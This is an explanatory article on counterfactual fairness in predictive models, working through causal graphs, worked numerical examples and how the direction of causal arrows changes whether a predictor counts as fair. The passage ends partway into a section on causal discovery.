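# Counterfactual fairness: why the direction of causal arrows matters, and when hidden confounders make unfairness impossible to correct

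## What counterfactual fairness asks and how it is computed

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging whether an automated prediction discriminates by race, sex, disability or another characteristic that should not count. A predictor meets it if each person would have received the same prediction had that characteristic been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion for areas such as insurance, lending, hiring and predictive policing, where a model trained on past decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them.

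Checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, which is a theory of what causes what. A bank can count how often its predictor rejects men and women, but it can't observe what the predictor would have decided for a particular woman had she been a man. Her job, income and address might then have been different too, and the predictor uses those. The causal model is needed to work out which of them would have changed and by how much, so two people with different causal models can disagree about whether the same predictor is fair.

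The protected attribute, written A, is the characteristic that should not affect the decision. Choosing it is a legal or moral matter that comes before any mathematics. In employment, credit and housing, discrimination law lists the protected characteristics, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020); elsewhere the choice depends on the task and the history of the place. A can also combine several characteristics, such as race and sex. Black women have lost employment cases because they could show neither discrimination against women in general nor discrimination against Black people in general. X stands for everything else on record about the person, Y for the outcome of interest, such as a loan default, and Ŷ for the prediction of Y.

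### Causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill, whose knob and flame run from 0 for off to 3 for high:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
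- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations have a direction. The variable on the left is the effect, and the variables on the right are its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal graph, which must contain no loops. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. The gas knob's descendants are the gas level, the flame and the meat, but not the igniter.

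Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which in the model means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Suppose the knob is at high, and someone overrides it with kerosene and a match so that the flame burns low. Now Flame = 1 and the meat comes out rare, but the knob is still at high. An intervention can change only the variable itself and its descendants. Most reasoning about counterfactual fairness applies this fact to A.

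The grill model has no randomness. A model of people can't leave it out, so its equations also contain background factors, written U. These are factors such as temperament, luck, and family circumstances, which influence the recorded variables but aren't effects of any of them. The model assigns U a probability distribution. Once the values of U are fixed, the equations determine everything else, so one can think of a set of values for U as a particular person at a particular moment.

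### Seeing, doing, and what would have been

The encyclopedia's second example separates three questions that everyday language does not distinguish. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one morning in five. On those mornings, she eats a banana on the way to work with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other mornings, both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines, and Cheryl cannot tell when she has the deficiency. The deficiency is therefore a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of two variables in the model. When a graph omits such a cause, a double-headed arrow between its two effects represents it.

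The probability that Cheryl gets a migraine is about 12 percent on mornings when she happens to skip her banana, against 65 percent on mornings when she eats one. Skipping it is good evidence that she has no deficiency. If someone took her bananas away, the probability would be 26 percent, the same as if someone made her eat one, because intervening cuts the link between the deficiency and what she eats. The 12 percent is P(migraine | no banana), and the 26 percent is P(migraine | do(no banana)).

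Suppose Cheryl ate a banana this morning and got a migraine. In this model, she would certainly have had the migraine without the banana, because the banana does not appear in the equation for the migraine. The same model therefore gives 12, 26 and 100 percent as correct answers to three questions that sound alike.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist on whose framework this work builds, ranks the three kinds of question as rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* pairs association with seeing and intervention with doing. Each step up needs strictly stronger assumptions or data, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) stresses. A randomised trial could establish the figure of 26 percent, but not what would have happened on this particular morning, since nobody can live the same morning twice. The same difficulty applies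 to the counterfactual question of whether an applicant would have been offered the same loan had she been a man.

### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every combination of observed features x and protected attribute a,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. Ŷ with the subscript a′ stands for the prediction that a person with background factors U would receive if an intervention set A to a′, and Ŷ with the subscript a for the prediction if A were set to a. To the right of the bar stands what is known about the actual person, and it is the same on both sides. In words: take someone with features x and attribute a, and use those facts to learn what one can about the person's background factors. The distribution of predictions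 for that person must then be the same whether A keeps its actual value or takes another.

The condition X = x describes the actual person and serves as evidence about U. It does not hold X at x in the imagined world, where X may change if it is a descendant of A. Counterfactual fairness therefore differs from a comparison of two people who have the same X and a different A, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example in the supplement to their paper. Let X = A + U, and let the predictor be λU for some non-zero λ. Changing A for one person leaves U unchanged, so the prediction does not change and the predictor is counterfactually fair. But two people with the same X and different values of A must also have different values of U, so their predictions differ by λ times the gap in A.

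The definition also constrains only the prediction, so Y itself may depend on A. It does not require accuracy. Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who proposed the criterion, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that flipping a coin would satisfy it. A useful predictor must meet a further requirement, usually that it minimises prediction error subject to the constraint.

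### Three steps to a counterfactual

The example that opens the 2017 paper concerns car insurance. An insurer wants to predict each customer's accident rate Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also gives people a taste for red cars, X. The insurer cannot observe U. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The graph is A → X ← U → Y, and in linear form the equations are

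$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U,$$

with A and U independent and none of the coefficients zero.

As a made-up example, let α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 10. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let X be a score for how strongly someone prefers red. A customer has A = 1 and X = 5. What would X have been if A had been 0?

1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors from what is known. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, this customer has U = 3.
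2. *Action*: replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. *Prediction*: recompute whatever follows from A, keeping the inferred U. Now X = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, while Y, which does not depend on A, stays at 30.

The order of the steps matters because the evidence about the customer comes from the actual world, and we have to infer U from it before changing anything. In this example, we can calculate U exactly from A and X. More often, many values of U fit the evidence, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them, and the last step gives a distribution of counterfactual outcomes. This is why the definition compares distributions rather than single numbers.

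We can now test an existing predictor by running it on the actual customer (A = 1, X = 5) and on the counterfactual version (A = 0, X = 3), then comparing the predictions. For yes-or-no predictions over a whole dataset, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two summary figures, the share of negative predictions that become positive in the counterfactual world and the share of positive predictions that become negative. Reporting the two separately shows in which direction A changes predictions.

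### Building a fair predictor

To construct a fair predictor rather than test an existing one, Kusner and colleagues use the lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A.

To prove this, let W be any variable that does not descend from A, and suppose we carry out the three steps twice, setting A first to a and then to a′. Abduction uses the same evidence both times, so it gives the same distribution for U. Action changes only the equation for A. Prediction then recomputes W, whose value depends on U, W's own equation and the equations of W's ancestors. The equation for A is not among these, because if A were an ancestor of W, W would be a descendant of A. W therefore has the same value in both calculations for every value of U. The same is true of any function of non-descendants of A, so the two distributions in the definition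 must be equal.

Background factors have no causes within the model, so they can never be descendants of A. The lemma therefore allows a predictor to use U freely, provided we can work out its value. The converse is false, because a predictor can use descendants of A and still be fair if A's influence cancels out, though in general it will not.

How much a predictor can use depends on how much its designer is willing to assume, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

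At Level 1 the predictor uses only observed features that do not descend from A. The designer needs to know which features those are and nothing else about the causal model. But there may be few or none, since race and sex can affect nearly everything an institution records about a person. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same objection.

Level 2 adds latent variables, which are unobserved but which the designer believes influence the observed ones. For example, Kusner and colleagues postulated that a law student's "knowledge" influences both grades and test scores. The causal model gives a probability distribution for the latent variable, conditional on each person's x and a. Their procedure draws many samples from that distribution for each person in the training data, then fits a predictor of Y to the samples and any observed non-descendants. For a new person,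 it averages the predictions over the distribution of the latent variable.

At Level 3 the designer assumes that each variable equals a function of its observed causes plus an error term, so that X = f(A) + e. Once f is known, the error can be calculated as X − f(A). In practice, this is done by residual correction, which predicts the feature from A, subtracts the prediction, and uses the remainder as an input to the predictor. Level 3 extracts the most information of the three levels because it recovers an exact value of e for every person. It also assumes the most, including that a person's error would have been the same had A been different, which no observation of that person can confirm.

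### The red car, with and without an extra arrow

An insurer worried about discrimination might simply leave race out of the model and predict accidents from car colour. The usual name for this policy is fairness through unawareness. Write v_A and v_U for the variances of A and U. A least-squares regression of Y on X alone then gives X the coefficient

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\beta\gamma v_U}{\alpha^2 v_A + \beta^2 v_U},$$

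which is not zero. Changing A from a to a′ moves X by α(a′ − a) and so moves the prediction by λα(a′ − a). The predictor is unfair. If the two groups in the numerical example are equally large and U has mean 0 and variance 1, the fitted line is 5X − 5. The customer with X = 5 gets a prediction of 20, and would have got 10 had A been 0.

Putting race back in solves the problem. The equation for X rearranges to U = (X − αA)/β, and therefore

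$$Y = \gamma U = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A.$$

Y is an exact linear function of X and A, so a regression on both recovers these coefficients without error. Its prediction is γU, and U does not descend from A, so the lemma applies. With the example's numbers, the predictor is 10X − 20A, which gives 50 − 20 = 30 for the actual customer and 30 − 0 = 30 for the counterfactual one. The negative coefficient on A removes the part of the colour preference that comes from race and leaves the part that comes from aggression, as residual correction does at Level 3.

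So a fair predictor may need to use the protected attribute, because the same score can be evidence of different things in different people. In Silva's university admissions example, a disability lowers grades or leaves them unchanged, and two candidates, one with the disability and one without, have the same grade. The predictor is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of the grades each candidate would get with and without the disability. The disabled candidate would have done at least as well without the disability, and the other candidate would have done no better with it, so the disabled candidate's prediction is at least as high.

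Changing A while leaving X alone therefore cannot replace the three steps. *CAFP* (2026) proposes a method that does this, evaluating a trained model at both values of A and averaging the results without a causal model. Applied to the predictor 10X − 20A, the averaging gives 10X − 10. The customer's prediction is now 40, but it would have been 20 if A had been 0, which would have made X 3. If the red car model is right, the averaging has made a fair predictor unfair.

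Everything so far depends on car colour having no effect on accidents. Suppose it has one, of strength θ, so that the graph gains an arrow X → Y and the second equation becomes Y = γU + θX. The insurer runs the same regression on X and A. Y is still an exact linear function of the two:

$$Y = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}(X - \alpha A) + \theta X = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta} + \theta\right)X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A.$$

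Substituting αA + βU for X shows what the regression now predicts:

$$\hat{Y} = (\gamma + \theta\beta)U + \theta\alpha A.$$

The last term contains A, so changing A from a to a′ changes the prediction by θα(a′ − a), which makes the predictor unfair. The supplement to the 2017 paper has the same result but gives the coefficient of U as γ − α²θv_A/(βv_U). That expression comes from leaving θ out of the covariance between X and Y. With the full covariance, the coefficient is γ + θβ, which matches the substitution above. The term θαA is the same in both cases.

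A fair alternative is to first recover U from X and A, then regress Y on U alone. With θ = 1, the four predictors treat the customer with A = 1 and X = 5 as follows.

| True equation for Y | Inputs to the regression | Fitted predictor | Prediction | Prediction had A been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 10U | X | 5X − 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Y = 10U | X and A | 10X − 20A | 30 | 30 |
| Y = 10U + X | X and A | 11X − 20A | 35 | 33 |
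| Y = 10U + X | U | 11U + 1 | 34 | 34 |

The predictor in the third row is unfair because it reproduces Y exactly, and Y now depends on A. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the graph with the extra arrow using an example from policing, in which A is race, X is the neighbourhood where someone lives and Y is an arrest record. Historical segregation makes neighbourhood depend on race, and neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would therefore reproduce the effect of race on arrests. An arrow directly from A to Y, of strength η, has a similar result, since the regression on X and A then returns γU + ηA, which also depends on A.

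The same reasoning applies to lending. Suppose a loan applicant is qualified for a job but the employer is prejudiced. With one value of A, the applicant is unemployed and more likely to default, and with the other, the applicant has the job. Even a lender who predicted defaults perfectly would not be counterfactually fair, because default (Y) depends partly on the employer's prejudice.

### Demographic parity

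The most common non-causal alternative is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid A = a')$$

for all y, a and a′. It belongs on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. Anyone with a list of predictions and group memberships can check it, with no causal model and no dispute about what would have happened to whom.

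Demographic parity doesn't measure how group membership affects individuals. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. Group membership A is 0 or 1, and U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of A. People with U = 1 receive a prediction equal to A, and people with U = 0 receive the opposite, 1 − A. Half of each group gets the favourable prediction, so demographic parity holds. Yet everyone would have received the opposite prediction had A been different. The group rates don't show this because membership helps half of each group and harms the other half.

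A counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity if A and X determine the background factors exactly and the predictor uses only those factors and other variables that are independent of A. The predictor γU in the red car example satisfies both criteria. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar implication for a causal model of graduate admissions that excludes confounding.

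A predictor can also be counterfactually fair without satisfying demographic parity if A has a cause. For example, a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not a descendant of it. If A is the child's race alone, the lemma implies that any predictor based on the mother's race is counterfactually fair, however much its predictions differ between the two groups. Kusner and colleagues respond that if this seems odd, the problem is the list of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race.

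## How reversing an arrow changes the verdict

When A is a child's race, a predictor based on the mother's race is counterfactually fair only because the arrow runs from mother to child. Nobody doubts the direction of that arrow, but informed people disagree about many others, and the verdict can depend on those too. The argument has three premises:

1. Counterfactual fairness compares a person's prediction in the actual world with the prediction in a world where A is different.
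2. Between these two worlds, only A and its descendants can change.
3. The arrows determine what the descendants of A are. If A → X, then X is one of them. If X → A, it isn't, because a graph without loops can't also contain a path from A back to X.

Anyone who draws an arrow backwards may therefore change variables that should stay fixed, or fix variables that should change. Either mistake can make a fair predictor look unfair or an unfair one look fair. Ball (2018) showed in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning* that several kinds of mistake in causal models affect the fairness of the decisions.

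The first premise restates the definition, the second follows from what an intervention is, and the third follows from the meaning of "descendant". That leaves little to dispute except the word "may". Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows, which rule effects out. An arrow that is present allows an effect of any size, including zero. Reversing an arrow that stands for a tiny effect will barely change anyone's prediction. Kusner and colleagues found such an arrow in survey data on 21,790 American law students. They tested two ordinary predictors of first-year grades that used students' earlier grades and admission test scores. Changing a student's sex in the causal model barely changed either prediction, because sex had almost no effect on the earlier grades or the test scores.

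Reversing the arrows can greatly change the effect of an intervention. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, give a simple example. A coin flip decides Z, X copies Z, and Y copies X. If someone sets X to 0, Y will also be 0. Now suppose the arrows are reversed, so that the coin decides Y, X copies Y, and Z copies X. If someone sets X to 0, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without intervention, all three values always agree in both cases, so the records look the same.

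### Disability and income

Let A be the severity of a person's disability and X their income. A disability can lower income by limiting the work someone can do, or because employers discriminate. A low income can also lead to disability, through dangerous jobs, bad housing or medical care that comes too late. Suppose that both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, that they are jointly normal, and that their correlation is −0.6. If disability affects income, the equations are

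$$A = U_A, \qquad X = -0.6A + U_X, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_X) = 0.64.$$

If income affects disability, they are

$$X = U_X, \qquad A = -0.6X + U_A, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_A) = 0.64.$$

In each model the two background factors are independent, and the variance of 0.64 is what keeps the total variance at 1.

A lender is choosing between two credit scores. One is income, X. The other comes from residual correction. A regression of income on disability, A, predicts −0.6A, and subtracting this from income leaves X + 0.6A.

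Suppose an applicant's disability is one standard deviation more severe than average (A = 1) and their income is one standard deviation below average (X = −1). What would each score have been if their disability had been of average severity (A = 0)?

If disability affects income, abduction gives U_X = −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Setting A to 0 then raises income to −0.4. If income affects disability, setting A to 0 cuts the arrow from income to disability and leaves income at −1.

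| True arrow | Score | Actual score | Score had A been 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → X | X | −1 | −0.4 | Unfair |
| A → X | X + 0.6A | −0.4 | −0.4 | Fair |
| X → A | X | −1 | −1 | Fair |
| X → A | X + 0.6A | −0.4 | −1 | Unfair |

In the last row, the correction creates the unfairness. Disability did not affect income, so there was nothing to remove, and adding 0.6A made a fair score depend on A.

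Counterfactual fairness treats a change in either direction as a violation, so the correction violates it even if it helps disabled applicants. The correction also lowers the score of anyone whose disability is less severe than average. And if the same score decided how much people had to pay towards their own care, those with higher scores would pay more.

Any set of records on disability and income is equally probable under both models, because both imply the same joint normal distribution, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.6. A hidden common cause, such as childhood poverty, could produce the same correlation without either arrow.

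Checking demographic parity doesn't help either. The covariance of X + 0.6A with A is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and because the variables are jointly normal, this makes them independent. So whichever way the arrow points, the corrected score satisfies demographic parity and income alone violates it. If income affects disability, counterfactual fairness gives the opposite verdict on both scores.

The only score that is fair under both models is one that ignores the applicant, like the coin flip that Silva mentions. To see why, let the score be any function f(A, X). If X → A, an intervention can set A to any value without changing X, so f must depend on income alone and can be written g(X). If A → X, raising A by d changes income by −0.6d. Since d can be any number, g must have the same value at every income. The lender could compromise with X + 0.3A, which changes by 0.3 for each unit of A under either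 model, though in opposite directions. This halves the worst-case change but is fair under neither model.

Income and disability probably influence each other over time. A graph can show this without a loop if each variable is tied to an age, for example income at 30 → disability at 40 → income at 50. A predictor may then use unadjusted income at 30 but not at 50, because only the latter is a descendant of disability at 40. A column labeled only "income" doesn't distinguish between them.

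### Protected attributes with causes of their own

Much of the literature avoids this problem by assuming that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute A. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024), for example, uses graphs in which A has only outgoing arrows. This assumption is reasonable for sex, because chance determines it at conception and so nothing on a loan application can have influenced it. The assumption is less reasonable for other attributes. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of marital status, which depends on sex because there are more widows than widowers.

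The direction of the arrow between nationality and income is also doubtful. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes a hypothetical tax authority that predicts fraud from income, based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Income runs from 0 to 1, and being a local rather than an immigrant raises it by 0.2. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so he would have had 0.7 as an immigrant, and the classifier is fair to him if it makes the same prediction for both incomes. This assumes that nationality affects income. But countries often require a minimum income for naturalisation. If that explained the association, the arrow would run from income to nationality. Bob's income would then still be 0.9 in the counterfactual world, and any classifier that used only income would pass the test.

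Criminal convictions also have causes, and some American states restrict their use in hiring. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, invented a set of hiring figures to show what can go wrong. Half of the applicants are men. Among the men, 99 percent have a conviction, compared with 1 percent of the women. The probabilities of being hired are:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
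|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| All applicants | 5.95% | 5.15% |

Convictions reduce the hiring rate, although the employer seems to slightly prefer people with convictions in the bottom row because almost all of them are men, whom the employer favours. Sex influences convictions and a conviction can't change anyone's sex, so averaging the first two rows with equal weights gives the effect of a conviction. If everyone had a conviction, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of people, and if nobody had one, 12.5 percent.

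If the arrow between sex and conviction were reversed, sex would be a descendant of conviction and would change with it, so the bottom row would be the correct comparison. The estimated effect of a conviction would go from minus 9 percentage points to plus 0.8, with no change in the data. Everyone knows which arrow is right in this example, but not from the hiring figures.

### Which definitions need which arrows

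Counterfactual fairness is one of several causal definitions of fairness, some of which require more knowledge of the graph than others. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) classifies them by which causal paths from A matter and what evidence about the person they take into account. If all paths matter and the definition uses no evidence about individuals, A must have no total effect on average. If all paths matter and the evidence is the person's own A and X, the definition is counterfactual fairness. If only some paths matter, the definition is a form of path-specific fairness, which requires that A have no effect on the outcome along the paths that count as unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that counterfactual fairness is the special case of path-specific fairness in which every path from A counts as unfair.

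Nabi and Shpitser formalised discrimination as an effect along particular paths. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), Chiappa and Gillam turned this idea into a requirement on decisions about individuals. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proposed a definition that concerns proxies for A, such as a person's name.

| Definition | Requirement on the predictor | Arrows one has to know |
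|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Predictions have the same distribution in every group | None |
| No total effect of A | Predictions have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives to A | Those that show which variables descend from A |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same holds for each person, given that person's x and a | Those that show which variables descend from A |
| Path-specific fairness | A has no effect along the paths that count as unfair | Those along the unfair paths, and those connecting them to other paths |
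| No proxy discrimination | Predictions have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives to the proxy | Those into the proxy and out of it |

For the second and third definitions, those arrows are enough for a Level 1 predictor. A predictor that corrects descendants of A and then uses them also needs the equations, or at least the size of A's effect on each descendant.

### Proxies

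Kilbertus and colleagues turned to proxies partly because it is hard to say what intervening on A itself would mean when A is someone's race or sex, and no randomised trial could do it. An employer can, however, change a proxy such as the name on a CV. Kusner and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on race, but they treat the intervention as shorthand for many narrower ones, such as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race. They think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause.

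In Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, a proxy is a descendant of A that should not affect the prediction. Choosing which descendants to label as proxies is a moral decision. Whether a variable is a descendant at all depends on the arrows. A predictor R then exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

for all values p and p′.

To see how direction matters, let A be race, P a measure of how poor someone's neighbourhood is, and X their savings. Suppose race affects both of the others and neighbourhood affects savings, perhaps because local prices are high and banks are far away:

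$$P = \delta A + U_P, \qquad X = \beta P + \kappa A + U_X.$$

The neighbourhood P and savings X have independent background factors, U_P and U_X. Leaving P out of the predictor isn't enough here, because P also affects X. Intervening to raise P by one unit changes X by β. The solution is to use X − βP in the predictor, since intervening on P doesn't change it.

The arrow could also point from savings to neighbourhood, because people with more savings can afford to live in better places. Intervening on the neighbourhood would then not change savings. A predictor based only on X would show no proxy discrimination, and subtracting βP would introduce it, which is the same mistake as in the disability example.

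The arrows into the proxy also matter, because they determine how to estimate β. Race affects both neighbourhood and savings, so if we regress savings on neighbourhood and subtract the fitted values, we attribute some of race's effect on savings to the neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues show that in this graph the simple regression gives the right answer only if A → P or A → X is missing.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys other definitions of proxy discrimination and finds that some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions. A purely statistical definition can be applied without knowing the causal arrows. But *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a legal argument that one can distinguish proxy discrimination from other indirect discrimination only by looking at causal mechanisms. On that view, a court would have to ask why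 the proxy is associated with the protected characteristic and how far the predictions result from the proxy.

### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of A on a prediction, which sometimes seems too strict. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants. Within departments, women did slightly better than men. If applicants choose their departments freely, one might argue that the university treated women fairly even though their sex affected their chances.

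Whether an effect along a path is acceptable can depend on the job, too. Nabi and Shpitser's example is a physical fitness test on which men and women perform differently. An employer may have good reason to use it when hiring construction workers but not when hiring accountants.

Plečko and Bareinboim use two simplified models of Berkeley admissions to show how much the paths from sex to admission matter. In both, men are 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. In the first model, sex affects admission only through department choice. Men choose the less selective departments with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5. Those departments admit 80 percent of applicants, and the others admit 10 percent. In the second model, department makes no difference, and the university admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women. Neither model is counterfactually fair.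 If the path through department choice counts as fair, only the second violates path-specific fairness.

We compute an effect along only some paths by giving A two values at once. Let M be a mediator, a variable on a path from A to Y. Then Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if A were a, but M had the value it would have had if A were a′. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to a nicotine patch. Smoking exposes people to nicotine and to smoke. If each affected health by its own route, the patch would show what happens when someone has a smoker's exposure to nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. In the Berkeley case, the corresponding question is how many women would have been admitted if the university had treated them as men but they had still applied to the departments they chose as women.

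A total effect of zero can hide two path-specific effects that cancel out. Salimi and colleagues describe a college where both departments choose applicants by their hobbies, which differ between men and women. Department A admits 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and department B does the opposite. Overall, the college admits 32 percent of each sex, because 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men apply to department A. If the women had kept their choice of department but had been admitted at the men's rates, 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 percent of them would have got in. Using hobbies therefore lowers women's admission rate by 36 percentage points, and their choice of departments raises it by the same amount.

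Kilbertus and colleagues offer a simpler version of the path-specific approach. They call a variable resolving if A influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory; department choice might be an example. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. This definition takes what they call the sceptic's view, that every path is suspect unless someone justifies it, while their definition of proxy discrimination takes the benevolent view, that a path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. They prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the variables can in general determine whether an optimal predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

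### When a reversal does no harm

Not every arrow affects every definition. Suppose A, which has no causes in the model, affects both a student's grades, G, and test scores, L. Grades and scores also influence each other, but it isn't clear in which direction. Perhaps good grades give students the confidence to do well in tests, or perhaps good scores get them into better classes. Here are two linear models with made-up numbers:

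| | If G → L | If L → G |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for grades | G = −2A + e_G | G = −A + 0.5L + e_G |
| Equation for test scores | L = −A + 0.5G + e_L | L = −2A + e_L |
| Total effect of A on grades | −2 | −2 |
| Total effect of A on test scores | −2 | −2 |

The error terms are normal and independent of A and of each other. In both models, the error variance is 1 for the variable that comes first and 0.75 for the other. The two models imply the same joint distribution of A, G and L.

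They also give every student the same counterfactual. Had A been lower by 1, grades and scores would each have been higher by 2. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. In a linear model, substituting one equation into the other always gives

$$G = \tau_G A + R_G, \qquad L = \tau_L A + R_L,$$

where the remainders R_G and R_L depend only on the errors. A has no causes, so it is independent of the remainders, and regressions of G and L on A alone recover τ_G and τ_L. Those regressions give the same result whichever way the arrow between G and L points. Changing A then shifts each variable by its own τ and leaves the remainders alone. A predictor that is counterfactually fair under one model is therefore counterfactually fair under the other.

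Kusner and colleagues rely on this in their Level 3 predictor for law students. They regress grades and test scores separately on race and sex, and use the two sets of residuals to predict first-year grades. They allow the two error terms to be correlated, so they don't have to decide whether grades affect scores or scores affect grades. Their predictor's typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables, including race and sex.

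The reversal does change path-specific effects. Suppose a school ranks students by the sum of their grades G and test scores L. Teachers mark down students with A = 1, so the arrow A → G counts as unfair, while A → L counts as fair. If grades influence test scores, the unfair marking lowers grades by 2, which lowers test scores by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the sum falls by 3. If test scores influence grades, the unfair marking lowers grades by 1 and doesn't affect test scores. The total effect of A on the sum is −4 in both cases, but the school should give back 3 points under the first model and 1 under the second.

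Chiappa and Gillam derive the general formula for a linear model with two mediators, where M comes first and L second. If the direct arrow A → Y and the arrow A → M are unfair, the unfair effect of raising A from 0 to 1 is

$$w_{A \to Y} \;+\; w_{A \to M}\, w_{M \to Y} \;+\; w_{A \to M}\, w_{M \to L}\, w_{L \to Y}.$$

Each w is the strength of the arrow in its subscript, and each term multiplies the strengths along one unfair path. The last term includes the arrow between the mediators, M → L, because it carries the effect of A → M on to L, even though nobody has called that arrow unfair. Their method subtracts the unfair effect from the prediction and keeps the rest of the information in M and L. Averaging over the mediators would discard that information.

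The harmless reversal also depends on A having a direct arrow to both grades and test scores. If A affected test scores only through grades, the graph would be A → G → L. Reversing the second arrow would give A → G ← L. Test scores would then no longer be a descendant of A, so a predictor based on them would go from unfair to fair.

Linearity also matters. Fernandes Machado and colleagues propose a method that works for more general models by preserving ranks. It goes through the variables in the order of the graph and gives each person the value that has the same rank in the other group, among people who match the person's counterfactual on that variable's causes. The order can then affect the result. Suppose grades and test scores are jointly normal in both groups, with means of 0 and variances of 1, but their correlation is 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. A student in the first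 group has a grade of 1 and a test score of 1.

If G → L, the grade stays at 1, because grades have the same distribution in both groups. Among first-group students with a grade of 1, test scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so this student's score of 1 is 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. In the second group, that rank corresponds to a test score of 0.58. If L → G, the test score stays at 1 and the grade falls to 0.58. A predictor that uses only test scores is unfair under the first graph and fair under the second.

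If only the total effect matters, then, one can often leave some arrows unspecified. Plečko and Bareinboim's Standard Fairness Model sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, variables it doesn't influence, variables it may influence, and the outcome. The model doesn't specify the arrows within a group. They apply it to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend. Their graph puts juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge in the group that race may influence, and doesn't specify how those three influence one another. If someone thought it fair for race to affect the prediction through the current charge but not through prior offences, they would have to specify those arrows.

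An experiment in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* suggests how much each kind of arrow matters. Using simulated data with a protected attribute, A, and two features, an algorithm proposed causal graphs from 100 resampled versions of the data. Each graph gave every person a counterfactual, which a classifier then scored. For logistic regression, the variance of a person's score across the graphs averaged 0.0126. The experimenters then added their own requirement that A come before the two features, which cut the variance to 0.0006. Further restrictions on the order only reduced it to 0.0005. For a random forest, a less stable classifier, the same steps reduced the variance from 0.0277 to 0.0183 and then 0.0166.

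## What data can and cannot reveal about direction

Records of only two variables, such as disability and income, can't show which affects the other. With three or more variables, the records can show the direction of some of the arrows, because variables that are independent under one arrangement of arrows may be associated under another. Causal discovery algorithms test which variables are independent and infer the arrows from the results.

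### Chains and colliders

Let A be how religious someone is, B how far from the city centre they live, and C their income. Here are three theories about how the three are related:

- A → B → C. Religious people move to be near their place of worship, and where they live affects which jobs they can get.
- A ← B ← C. Income determines where people can afford to live, and neighbours influence one another's religion.
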